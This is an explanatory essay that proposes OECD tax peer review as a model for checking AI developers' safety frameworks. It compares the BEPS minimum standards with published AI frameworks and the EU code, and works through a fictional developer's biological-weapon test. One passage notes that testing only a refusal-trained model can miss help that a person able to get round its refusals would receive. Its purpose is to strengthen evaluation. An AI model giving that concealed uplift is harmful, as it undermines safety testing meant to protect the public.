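# OECD tax peer review as a model for checking AI developers' safety commitments

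## The tax standards, the AI safety frameworks and the problem of checking them

In international peer review, the parties to an agreement assess one another against criteria they have all accepted. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich states, runs such a system for corporate tax. More than 140 countries and territories use it to check whether each of them has implemented four agreed measures against tax avoidance, without an independent inspectorate. AI developers, meaning here the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made public commitments about how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Outsiders have trouble telling whether developers keep these commitments, and the tax system is one possible model for checking them.

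### Profit shifting

In law, a multinational is a group of separate companies in different countries that trade with one another. This gives the group some freedom to choose where its profit appears.

Suppose a group makes 100 million dollars of profit a year selling software in Country A, where the tax rate on profits is 25 per cent. It owes A 25 million. The group then moves its trademark and code to a subsidiary with an office and two employees in Country B, where the rate is 5 per cent. The company in A now pays the subsidiary 80 million a year to use them. A lets companies deduct royalties, so only 20 million of profit remains there, and the group owes A 5 million in tax. It owes B 4 million on the other 80 million. The group's total tax has dropped from 25 million to 9 million and A has lost 20 million, although the programmers and customers have not moved.

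Tax officials call this base erosion and profit shifting, or BEPS. Interest on loans within a group can shift profits in the same way as the royalty. Most such schemes are legal, according to the OECD's *Base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS)*, which puts the loss to governments at 100 to 240 billion dollars a year, or 4 to 10 per cent of global corporate income tax revenue. Developing countries suffer disproportionately because they rely more heavily on that tax. The OECD's *Background Brief Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2017) already gave this range, as a conservative estimate, when the reforms had barely begun, so it indicates the size of the original problem but doesn't show whether the reforms worked.

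Country A has limited options on its own. If it refuses the deduction, it may tax money that B also taxes, and the group may prefer to invest in a neighbouring country that applies less scrutiny. B is 4 million better off and has little reason to help.

### The 2015 package and the Inclusive Framework

In September 2013, the OECD and the G20, a forum of the largest economies, drew up a plan of 15 actions on international tax. G20 leaders endorsed the finished package at their Antalya summit in November 2015. The OECD describes the package as the first substantial renovation of the international tax rules in almost a century.

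Much of the package is loose. Governments agreed a general direction on interest deductions, hoping that national rules would converge, and settled for guidance on making taxpayers disclose aggressive schemes. But four of the actions contain a minimum standard, which every participant must implement. According to the OECD brief, these four were singled out because inaction by some states would harm others, including by making them less competitive. That also explains why states might review each other, since each government has a direct interest in knowing whether its neighbour has done what it promised.

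The Antalya summit also asked the OECD to create a body that any willing country could join. This body, the Inclusive Framework on BEPS, first met in Kyoto on 30 June 2016 with 82 members and had 94 by the following January. Guatemala became the 148th member on 12 January 2026, according to the accounting firm EY's *Guatemala joins OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2026), and the OECD's *Keynote address to EU Tax Symposium* (2026) gave the same total in March. Some members are not sovereign states, including the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands (OECD, 2025). Both are known for not taxing company profits, so the membership extends well beyond the countries that were losing revenue.

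A new member must commit to the whole package and pay an annual fee, which is lower for developing countries. It does not have to comply immediately. EY notes that Guatemala, for example, has no specific deadline for meeting the four standards. Members are nominally equal and decide by consensus.

How equal the Inclusive Framework's members are is open to dispute. Kingma (2021), in *The 11th Meeting of the Inclusive Framework on BEPS*, points out that 44 OECD and G20 countries wrote the minimum standards and that later members had to accept them to join. Kingma, a tax scholar at Maastricht University, considers this the most important criticism of the arrangement. It would apply at least as strongly to an AI scheme that three or four leading companies drafted and then opened to the rest. Kingma also classes the 2015 package as soft law, meaning commitments that are not legally binding in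 themselves. In that respect, the tax project began closer to the AI companies' voluntary promises than its present size suggests.

### The four minimum standards

- Action 5 concerns harmful tax practices, chiefly special low-tax regimes, which a state may offer only to companies that carry on substantial activity there. It also has a transparency half, as the OECD explains: a tax authority that issues a ruling on one company's tax treatment must send the relevant information, unprompted, to other states whose revenue the ruling could affect.
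- Action 6 concerns treaty shopping, which the OECD's *Action 6 Prevention of tax treaty abuse* describes as an attempt to obtain the benefits of a tax treaty between two countries without being resident in either. Members must state in their treaties that they do not intend to create openings for avoidance, and must add one of three sets of rules against the practice.
- Action 13 obliges large multinationals, those with revenue of at least 750 million euros according to the OECD, to file a country-by-country report. The report breaks down the group's revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets by country, as the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) sets out, and tax authorities share it with one another.
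- Action 14 concerns the mutual agreement procedure, through which the tax authorities of two treaty partners settle a dispute about who may tax what. Under the OECD's *Action 14 Mutual Agreement Procedure*, members must give taxpayers access to the procedure, aim to close cases within 24 months on average, and carry out what the two authorities agree.

The four standards mostly change what A's tax officials can find out, and none of them forbids the royalty in the example. If the software group is large enough to file a country-by-country report, the officials will see that it has 80 million dollars of profit and two employees in B, and will know where to start asking questions.

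### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. These capabilities typically include the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to carry out cyberattacks, or to automate AI research. For each one, the developer describes a threshold and the measures it will take once a model reaches it. It might tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone who steals them run the model), block certain uses, or withhold the model from release.

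Anthropic published the first prominent AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three companies did this on their own initiative. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which made publishing such a framework the expected practice. Each signatory undertook to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

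The Seoul text contains little on verification. The companies agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks. The words "if at all" allowed a signatory to answer that outsiders take no part, and neither the companies nor the two governments created a body to follow up.

By late 2026 the Seoul commitments are mainly of historical interest, because laws now impose similar requirements. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its accompanying code of practice calls for a written framework.

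The developers still write the documents, set most of the thresholds in them and can revise them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. States have a similar worry about tax competition, but under the OECD system they don't each draft their own minimum standard and amend it when a neighbour cuts taxes.

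### Four ways of checking a promise

Corporate tax makes use of four different kinds of check, and AI has at least the beginnings of each.

| Kind of check | Who judges | In corporate tax | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The party that made the promise | A multinational files its country-by-country report | A developer publishes its own safety results with a new model |
| Peer review | Other parties to the same agreement, who take their turn under review | Members of the Inclusive Framework assess one another | Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, as a one-off exercise |
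| Third-party audit | An outside organisation that is neither the developer, a competitor nor the state | An accounting firm examines a company's accounts | Specialist evaluators test models by arrangement with the developer |
| Inspection by an authority | A public body with legal powers | A tax office audits a company and can demand its books | The European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models |

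Checkers differ in what they can see and what they want. A company reporting on itself has all the information and an obvious interest in a favorable result. An auditor has less of an interest, but is usually paid by the company it examines and sees only what the contract allows. An inspector can demand information if a legislature has granted the power and the funding to use it. Peers cannot compel anyone, but they know the subject from their own work and stand to lose if others cheat.

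Officially, the tax reviews share that last motive. SIF's *Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2025), a statement by the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance, gives their aim as a global level playing field in tax competition. The Global Forum, a sister body for the exchange of tax information that dates from 2009, was already reviewing its participants this way before 2016, and the Inclusive Framework built its own process along similar lines. Governments evidently find the results useful enough to continue. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Previews Peer Review Process for Global Minimum Tax Laws* (2026), members are now preparing another peer review, for the laws that implement a minimum tax on multinationals.

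### What a tax review examines

A BEPS review examines whether a state has adopted the rules and applies them, not whether any company pays the right tax.

The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), the most recent review of country-by-country reporting, covers 142 jurisdictions. It examines each one's domestic legal and administrative framework, its framework for exchanging reports with other states, and whether its tax authority keeps the reports confidential and uses them appropriately. For Country A, the reviewers ask whether a law makes large groups file, whether agreements to exchange the reports are in force, and whether officials handle the reports properly. They do not open the software group's report or ask whether 80 million dollars is a fair price for a trademark and some code, so Country A could satisfy them on every point in the same year that it loses its 20 million.

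The reviews cover more than legislation. Under Action 14, for instance, members report statistics on their disputes, and the OECD tracks how long tax authorities take to close them. But even these reviews examine only the authority's conduct. The two governments and the taxpayer decide whether it reached the correct tax figure in a given case.

The system is workable largely because of this restraint. Reviewers can do most of their work from laws, treaties, official statistics and a government's answers to questions, and no multinational has to show its books to a foreign state that might favour its competitors. The national tax office, which has inspectors and the legal power to send them in, decides the harder question of what a particular company owes.

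In a similar review of AI developers, the developer would take the place of the state and its models the place of the companies. Reviewers would check whether the developer had adopted a framework, run the tests it promised and acted on the results. This would establish procedural compliance, meaning that the developer took the promised steps, whether or not they made the system safe. A favorable report would be useful, because a developer that skips its own tests gives reason to worry, but it would not show whether the tests were any good.

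In tax, other people are employed to deal with the question that peer reviewers don't examine, but AI has much less of this second layer of checking. The developer sets the threshold, usually runs the test and decides what the result means, and in most countries no public inspector examines the model afterwards. It is also harder for outsiders to check whether procedures were followed. Anyone can look up whether a country has passed a reporting law, but the records of a safety test are on the developer's own servers.

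## Turning a standard into criteria a reviewer can check

Governments negotiated the four minimum standards as part of long reports, which are hard to assess a country against. The members of the Inclusive Framework therefore agreed terms of reference for each standard, which list the elements a country must show it has fulfilled. The terms add no new duties. If those for Action 14 differ from the 2015 report behind them, reviewers must follow the report, according to the OECD's *BEPS Action 14 on More Effective Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (2016).

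### Tax rulings under Action 5

Suppose the software group, before moving its trademark and code to Country B, asks B's tax authority to confirm in writing how it will tax the royalties. The authority's answer is a tax ruling. Country A's officials would like to know about the ruling because it would help them understand where 80 million dollars of profit has gone. The OECD's *BEPS Action 5 on Harmful Tax Practices* (2021) divides the two countries' duties into four elements: information gathering, exchange, confidentiality and statistics.

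For information gathering, B must recognise the ruling as one of five types that count. These include advance pricing agreements, in which an authority approves the prices a group will use for its internal transactions, and rulings on special low-tax regimes. B must then identify the other countries the ruling affects. A is one of them, because the company there pays the royalty, and so is any country where the subsidiary's immediate or ultimate parent is resident. B also needs some form of supervision to catch rulings that its officials overlook.

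To exchange the information, B needs a domestic law and an international agreement that allow it to do so. It must fill in every mandatory field of a standard template and send the template on time. Under the 2021 terms, B had to send it within three months of the day the ruling reached its competent authority, the office that deals with foreign tax administrations. If A then asked for the full text of the ruling, B had 90 days to supply it or report on progress.

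The three-month limit no longer applies. Members now have six months from the date they issue a ruling, according to EY's *OECD publishes 'Revised BEPS Action 5 Transparency Framework on Tax Rulings'* (2025). The OECD's *Revised BEPS Action 5 Transparency Framework on Tax Rulings* confirms that the new terms cover reviews from the 2025 review year onwards. The new limit also starts earlier, because the three months didn't include the weeks a ruling spent in another department, although B was supposed to pass it on without undue delay. EY also notes that A must now justify a request for the full text. It has to show that the ruling is relevant, and either show that it has already tried to get the text from the taxpayer or explain why asking could endanger an investigation.

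As the recipient, A must keep the information confidential. It needs treaty terms and laws that restrict who may see the information, and effective penalties for leaks. To check this, the reviewers mostly adopt the conclusions of the Global Forum, which already inspects how countries protect tax data. B must report how many exchanges it sent, for which types of ruling, and to whom. Some OECD reports count transparency about intellectual property regimes as a fifth element, but the 2021 terms include it under information gathering.

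Most of these elements have a yes or no answer, such as whether a law exists or whether B sent the template within six months. A few need judgement, such as whether penalties are effective or whether supervision is good enough to catch missing rulings. When the answer is yes or no, the finding can be very short. The OECD's *Harmful Tax Practices*, published in December 2025, records that India was late in exchanging information on advance pricing agreements and recommends that it send the information as soon as possible. India has received the same recommendation in every report since the one for 2017.

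### Twenty-one elements or three options

For Action 14, on settling tax disputes between treaty partners, the OECD document breaks the standard into a longer list of 21 elements: two on preventing disputes, ten on taxpayers' access to the procedure, six on resolving cases and three on carrying out what the two tax authorities agree. Many of them concern published rules or the wording of treaties. The 24-month average for closing cases has a sensible exception. If a country misses it because its treaty partner was slow, reviewers should not hold the delay against it.

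Two of the elements on resolving cases concern the officials who negotiate settlements. These officials must be able to agree to a settlement without the approval of the auditors who raised the original tax bill, and their employer may not judge them by how much tax revenue they preserve. It is easier for reviewers to check whether negotiators had a reason to be unfair than to judge whether a particular settlement was fair.

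The same document lists 12 best practices, such as suspending tax collection while a dispute is pending. Countries may mention the best practices they follow, but reviewers don't examine these practices or count them in the assessment. This helps in negotiations, because governments can accept as advice a practice they would never accept as an obligation. The division between the two lists is political as well as technical. Twenty countries had committed to binding arbitration for unresolved cases, yet the minimum standard only requires members to be open about their position on it.

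Action 6, against treaty shopping, is much shorter. Besides the statement against avoidance, a country's tax treaties must contain one of three sets of rules, which the OECD's *BEPS Action 6 on Preventing the Granting of Treaty Benefits* (2024) sets out:

- a principal purpose test, under which a tax authority can refuse a treaty benefit if obtaining it was one of the main reasons for an arrangement;
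- the same test together with a limitation on benefits, a list of conditions that a company must meet to show a real connection with the country whose treaty it uses;
- a detailed limitation on benefits together with some other rule against conduits, companies that merely pass income through.

In an Action 6 review, the reviewer only has to read the treaty to see whether the required words are there. But the standard is hard to breach. A country has to act only if another member asks it to, the two must agree on which option to use, and neither has a deadline. An old treaty with no protection may therefore not breach the standard. The rules are this lenient because a treaty needs two signatures, and it would be unfair to fault one country for what the other refuses to sign. As a result, the reviews mostly measure progress.

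### Why a shared text makes review cheap

The terms are the same for all members and mostly concern laws and procedures, so the secretariat can send everyone the same questions. Members must answer them without disclosing confidential information about a taxpayer. If two members disagree about what a term means, the group can settle the point once. According to the OECD, the latest Action 5 review covered 139 jurisdictions this way, 29 of which did not need a separate report because they could not issue relevant rulings. Countries that met every term in one round get fewer questions in the next.

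Some members can also get a lighter review under the same terms. Since 2023, a country with few disputes has been able to go through a simplified Action 14 review, according to EY's *OECD releases revised methodology for BEPS Action 14 peer reviews*. The threshold is an average of ten pending cases over three years, but a country below it can still face a full review if other members complain about its practice.

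Members can loosen a shared text, and extending the deadline from three months to six did so in most cases. But they had to agree on the change by consensus, after a review of how well the exchanges were working. The new deadline applies to all members, and a single member such as India could not have extended its own deadline alone.

### Keeping a promise and meeting a floor

An AI developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, so the word "compliance" is ambiguous for a reviewer. It may mean that the developer kept its own promise, or that it met a minimum standard common to all developers.

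If one developer promises to test its models every month and does so ten times in a year, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and does so once, reviewers who judge each by its own promise would fail the first and pass the second. This would encourage developers to promise less. Under a common minimum of, say, four tests a year, the first would pass and the second would fail.

But developers would probably agree only on a low common minimum. If reviewers checked only that minimum, the public would learn nothing about the more ambitious promises, which are often the reason for trusting a developer. It would be better to check each developer against both the minimum and its own promises, and to publish the two results separately. A developer then couldn't pass by promising nothing, or use a pass on the minimum to hide a broken promise.

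Some promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic has a similar clause. In the version they examined, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer had already created the same danger, reasoning that its own model would add little to the risk. To decide whether Anthropic had used this clause properly, a reviewer would need to know what the other developer's model could do and how well it was protected.

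### What the published frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers that had published one after the Seoul summit. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published any. They used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each group counts for a quarter of the total score. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they describe what a mature industry does rather than what any AI developer has agreed to.

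For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the matter, and 50 means it covers the matter moderately well but with important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the groups, and another did so for governance. Two more researchers then checked that the scores were consistent across developers.

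The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. These scores are little evidence of whether any developer is breaking its commitments, because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and the researchers looked only at the frameworks themselves. A company with good practices would score badly if its framework lacked detail, and a company could also get credit for promises it doesn't keep. The study gives the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results) although its framework had promised to share such results.

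The audit scores matter most for designing a review because they show how much outside checking developers have already accepted. The table lists the eight developers whose external audit provisions the study discusses.

| Developer | Overall score | Internal audit | External audit or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |
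| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |

The remaining four (Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver) scored zero on internal audit. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, promises an annual external audit of whether it complies with its framework. The researchers note that SaferAI helped to write that framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's high score.

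Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues count this limit as a gap, and it is one if the review is a developer's only outside audit. But members of the Inclusive Framework accept something close to this from one another, so a peer review with the same limit would require little of Anthropic beyond what it had already offered. OpenAI, by contrast, committed to outside checks of its security and outside stress tests of its safeguards, which are closer to the substance, but not to an audit of whether it follows its framework as a whole.

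None of the 12 developers promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all of them scored zero on that criterion.

The study also shows why it matters more for reviewers to share criteria than to have good ones. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Meta only 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI had assessed the commitments in the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch had assessed a wider range of safety practices. Both approaches are defensible, so a company that dislikes one result can point to the other. A government under review by the Inclusive Framework can do this less easily because it has agreed to the criteria beforehand.

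A developer that copied the best provision adopted by any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The researchers call this more encouraging figure the peer ceiling. A group drafting common terms could start from such provisions. Naver, for instance, promises to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. A reviewer could check the three-month interval as easily as the deadline for sending a tax ruling.

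### Frameworks that changed

The scores apply to particular versions of the policies, and one of the most important is already out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and version 3 of the policy in February 2026. Version 3 dropped the promise to pause training unilaterally if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind, and turned part of the policy into recommendations for the whole industry. Version 2.2 had been among the four that scored highest on stopping development when safeguards are inadequate, though each of them scored only 50 per cent.

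xAI's case is harder for a reviewer to judge. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. xAI had never adopted the draft as its final policy, so it is debatable whether it broke a commitment. But a reviewer who read only the final text would not know that the draft had contained these thresholds.

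Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, because tests go out of date and a threshold that made sense for one generation of models may be useless for the next. But the study notes that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell an improvement in method from a weakened commitment. Terms of reference could address much of this with two rules. Reviewers would judge each release by the framework in force when the developer decided to release the model, and a developer that changed its framework would have to publish the old wording, the new wording and its reasons.

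### The European code as common terms

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the nearest thing to a shared text for AI. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

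The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory must write a safety framework, identify and analyse the risks of each model, and decide whether those risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance. It must also protect the model against misuse and theft, say who in the company is responsible for which risk, report serious incidents and keep records. Every signatory must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Before releasing a model, the signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on it that includes the test results and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

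Some of the chapter's requirements are as firm as any in the tax terms. A signatory must give the AI Office its framework within five business days of adopting it, and must include with any update a log of what changed and why. It must report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and one that involves a death within ten. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

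By the time the Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers had signed. Of the 12 developers in the SaferAI study, seven had accepted the safety chapter. A company that does not sign is still subject to the Act but has to show compliance another way.

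The chapter only partly serves as terms of reference. Every signatory must define measurable levels of risk and say which it will accept, but each company chooses its own levels. Two signatories could test the same model, get the same result and reach opposite decisions while both comply. Many of the remaining duties depend on words such as "adequate" and "state of the art", and the AI Office, not the other signatories, decides what they mean. A group of developers that wanted to review one another could still borrow much from the Code, especially the deadlines, the change log and the list of compulsory risks, and would save years of negotiation.

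### One promise in six elements

The framework of Larkfield, a fictional developer, contains this promise: "Before releasing a new model, we will test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the result is above our threshold, we will add safeguards before release." A reviewer could divide the promise into six elements.

| Element | What Larkfield must show | Does it need judgement? |
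|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | It tested every new model | Some: an updated version of an old model may or may not be new |
| 2. Timing | It finished the tests before release | No: the reviewer compares two dates |
| 3. Quality of the test | The test would have revealed the ability if the model had it | Yes: this takes experts in biology and in testing models |
| 4. Threshold | It fixed the threshold before it saw the result | No, if the threshold is a number; yes, if it is a phrase |
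| 5. Decision | A named person compared the result with the threshold and recorded a decision | No |
| 6. Safeguards | It added safeguards before release, and they work | No for whether they exist; yes for whether they work |

How much judgement the fourth element needs depends on how Larkfield drafted its framework. Suppose Larkfield recruits volunteers without training in biology and asks them to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. The success rate is 18 per cent among those who can use only the internet and 30 per cent among those who have the model's help. If the framework refers to "meaningful" help, Larkfield and its reviewers can argue for months about whether 12 percentage points are meaningful. If it sets a threshold of 10 points, the model is over it and Larkfield has to add safeguards. Choosing that threshold still takes judgement, and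 the choice may be a poor one, but a review of procedure would not reopen it, just as a review of Country A does not reopen the price of the trademark.

Few real frameworks would allow such a simple check. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the 12 developers scored 10 per cent or less on setting numerical thresholds, and that most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Commitments on safeguards were even vaguer, and no developer gave a measurable target for them, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's refusals.

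A careless or dishonest developer could do the most damage by failing to meet the third element. Suppose that Larkfield tests only the finished version of the model, trained to refuse dangerous questions. The volunteers get refusals, the model appears to add two points, and Larkfield releases it without further safeguards. Larkfield tested a new model, on time, against a threshold it had fixed beforehand, and somebody signed the decision. The sixth element does not apply, because the result was below the threshold. Yet a person who knew how to get round the refusals might receive all the help that the test failed to find. Of the 12 developers in the study, five did not address at all whether their testers try as hard as a real attacker would.

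Terms of reference can reduce the need for expert judgement here but can't remove it, just as Action 14 addresses the fairness of settlements through rules about the people who negotiate them. The terms could require Larkfield to test a version of the model without the refusals, give the testers a minimum number of hours, and have a biologist from outside the company approve the design before the test begins. A reviewer with no training in biology could check all three requirements. Meeting them would not guarantee a good test, but the test Larkfield ran would no longer pass.

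## How a tax peer review is run, from questionnaire to published report

The terms of reference list what a country must show. A companion document, the methodology, sets out who asks the questions, who answers them and who approves the findings. Under the OECD methodology for tax rulings that applied to the reviews of 2021 to 2025, the reviewer was the Forum on Harmful Tax Practices. The Forum is a committee of officials who represent the members' governments, and the OECD's permanent staff, the secretariat, did most of the review work. Country B, whose tax authority gave the software group its ruling, would have gone through the same steps each year as every other member that issues such rulings.

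| Month | Step | Who sees the document |
|---|---|---|
| January | The secretariat sends B a questionnaire about the previous calendar year. B has six weeks to answer. | B and the secretariat |
| February | B returns the questionnaire. The secretariat checks it and asks B about gaps. | The Forum's delegates, on a secure website |
| March | The secretariat asks all members about their experience with B. They have four weeks to answer. | Each member sees its own answers |
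| April | The secretariat passes the members' comments to B, which may reply in writing. | B and the secretariat |
| June | The secretariat drafts B's section of the report. B has two weeks to comment. | B and the secretariat |
| July | The secretariat sends the whole draft to the Forum. Delegates have six weeks to comment. | The Forum's delegates |
| August | The secretariat revises B's section and shows B the changes. | B and the secretariat |
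| September onwards | The Forum approves the report, then the Inclusive Framework does, and the OECD publishes it. | Members, then the public |

### From the questionnaire to the peers' comments

B's questionnaire covers every element of the terms, and B attaches supporting material such as the text of its laws. B must leave out confidential information about particular taxpayers, so the secretariat can read B's law on exchanging rulings but can't see the ruling on the software group's royalties or check B's count of rulings against B's files. If a regional office issued a ruling and never told the ministry, B will give an honest but wrong answer, and the secretariat won't be able to tell.

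The secretariat checks each questionnaire for unclear answers, doubtful interpretations of the standard and signs that the member has not met it. It discusses these points informally with the member and may encourage it to submit a revised version. This is a sensible way to clear up misunderstandings, especially as members must answer in English or French. It also shows the member which answers worry the secretariat before other members comment. If the member's law forbids it to disclose something to the Forum, the member may withhold the information or give it to the secretariat, which removes it from the version that delegates see.

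In March, Country A can report that B's templates arrived late, that they contained fields that made no sense, or that everything went well. Commenting is voluntary, although the methodology strongly encourages it. The OECD says members submitted 94 peer questionnaires in the 2024 review, and it credits this feedback with prompting several countries to make what they send clearer.

Only B and the secretariat see what A wrote. If Country C has had the same trouble with B, it won't learn of A's complaint, and the secretariat has to spot the pattern. The methodology doesn't provide for anonymous comments, so A must consider its relations with B before it complains. But B has to describe its own conduct before it knows what its peers will report. If B writes in February that it sends every ruling on time and A writes in April that the last four were late, the secretariat can follow up on the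 contradiction.

### Drafting and approval

The secretariat writes the draft and proposes the recommendations. The country under review sees its section first and can discuss changes with the secretariat. The other members receive the text in July. If the secretariat has dropped a criticism by then, they can't tell whether the country disproved it or just objected strongly enough.

Delegates can compare the draft with B's questionnaire, but they don't have A's comments. The 2024 review contains separate reports on 110 jurisdictions, and delegates have six weeks in July and August to comment. A delegate whose government has no particular dispute with B has little reason to study B's section closely.

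The Forum then approves the report by written procedure, without a meeting, and passes it to the Inclusive Framework. Largely the same governments sit in both bodies, so the second approval adds more authority than scrutiny. It can also take months. In a separate Action 5 review of low-tax regimes, the Forum reached its conclusions in November 2025 and the Inclusive Framework approved them on 5 February 2026, according to the tax news service RegFollower (2026). The OECD published the results a week later.

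B's section of the published report is normally no more than two pages long. It contains the exchange statistics, the general tenor of the peers' comments, any recommendations, and any response B chooses to make, but no overall grade. The questionnaires, the peers' comments and the drafts stay confidential, so researchers outside government can't check how the secretariat reached its conclusion.

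Fixing a problem during a review generally doesn't remove the recommendation. If B fixes its procedures in mid-2025, while the review of 2024 is under way, it will generally still receive the recommendation for 2024, and the next review will take the fix into account. An AI scheme should copy this rule. Otherwise, a developer that released a model without the promised test could run the test after the questionnaire arrived and receive a report with no recommendation.

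### How much the reviewers observe for themselves

In a tax peer review, officials from other countries comment on their own dealings with the country under review, may comment on a draft and approve the final report. The secretariat does nearly everything else, working mostly from documents that the reviewed country has supplied. Its only outside evidence is the peers' comments and the Global Forum's work on confidentiality.

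In its 2024 review, the OECD lacked this information for Benin, Congo, Gabon, Liberia and Mauritania. Its findings on these members begin with "It is not known whether", followed by a basic requirement such as having a process for identifying rulings. All five received recommendations, so a member can't pass by staying silent. But a member that gave a complete, plausible and false account would do better than these five, unless a peer knew it was false.

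A similar secretariat would let AI developers keep sensitive details from competitors during a review. Larkfield, the fictional developer, would not want competitors to read how it runs its biological weapons test. Under a rule like the one for legally protected tax information, it could give the full account to the secretariat and a redacted version to its competitors. The competitors would then have to trust the secretariat's reading of the redacted passages, and the secretariat would need staff who understood them. OECD staff can read a tax statute without B's help, but few people outside the leading developers have run a demanding test of a new model.

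### What a treaty partner notices

How much country A knows about country B's conduct depends on the kind of dealings they have. Suppose B issues ten tax rulings in a year that affect companies in A, and sends A information on seven. A can see whether the seven templates are complete and on time. It doesn't know about the other three, and may give B a favourable review. A's auditors might later find one of them by chance in a local company's papers.

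A can check B's conduct more easily when it has asked B for something. If A's tax office requests the bank records of a company in B and hears nothing for eight months, it knows exactly what is missing. Tax disputes are even easier to check, because both countries have the same case on file. Under the Action 14 rules, the two authorities have counted cases by common definitions and worked to a common timeline since 2016, as the OECD explains. If B reports a case as closed and A reports it as pending, the statistics will show the mismatch.

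The Global Forum has the best figures on what peers report. It reviews how well countries answer one another's requests for tax information, so peers usually comment on the responses to their own requests. According to the OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026), the Forum invited comments on 82 jurisdictions between November 2024 and January 2025. It asked members to describe requests they had sent or received during 2023 and 2024.

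The OECD reports that 53 members supplied more than 800 comments, and that the Global Forum had analysed 405 of them by June 2026. In 70 per cent of these, the peer was satisfied overall. Another 17 per cent noted that the two countries could exchange information but had not yet tried. The remaining 13 per cent, or about 53 comments, raised at least one matter that needed a response. Peers typically complained that an office was hard to reach or gave no news of a pending request, and email problems caused some delays. The countries settled most of these matters between themselves. Four countries received a new recommendation because a peer's comment had pointed to a wider problem.

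The 70 per cent is hard to interpret because it covers only members that chose to comment, fewer than a third of the total, and may reflect politeness as well as good service. But the comments revealed faults that a questionnaire to the reviewed country would probably have missed, because an office that never answers its email may not know it has a problem.

AI developers have few comparable dealings with one another. Larkfield doesn't owe its rivals any documents, so skipping its biology test wouldn't deprive them of anything they were expecting. A rival can buy access to the released model and may find that a safeguard fails, but it still won't know whether Larkfield ran the test before release.

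The terms of reference could create a dealing of this kind by requiring Larkfield to send every participant a dated notice, without the results, after it completes the test and before it releases the model. Because a release is public, rivals would know if no notice had come before it. Country A has no such public signal when B issues a ruling. The notice would not prove that Larkfield had run the test well, or at all, but a false notice would be a specific false statement to every competitor, and an employee who knew the truth could expose it.

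### Whether a member can block its own report

Under the 2021 methodology, changes to the terms of reference or the methodology require consensus in the Forum, but a report on a member requires only the approval of the Forum and then of the Inclusive Framework. The methodology does not specify how many objections would defeat the report or whether the reviewed member takes part in the decision. The Inclusive Framework generally decides by consensus, so on paper a determined member might be able to hold up a report that criticises it.

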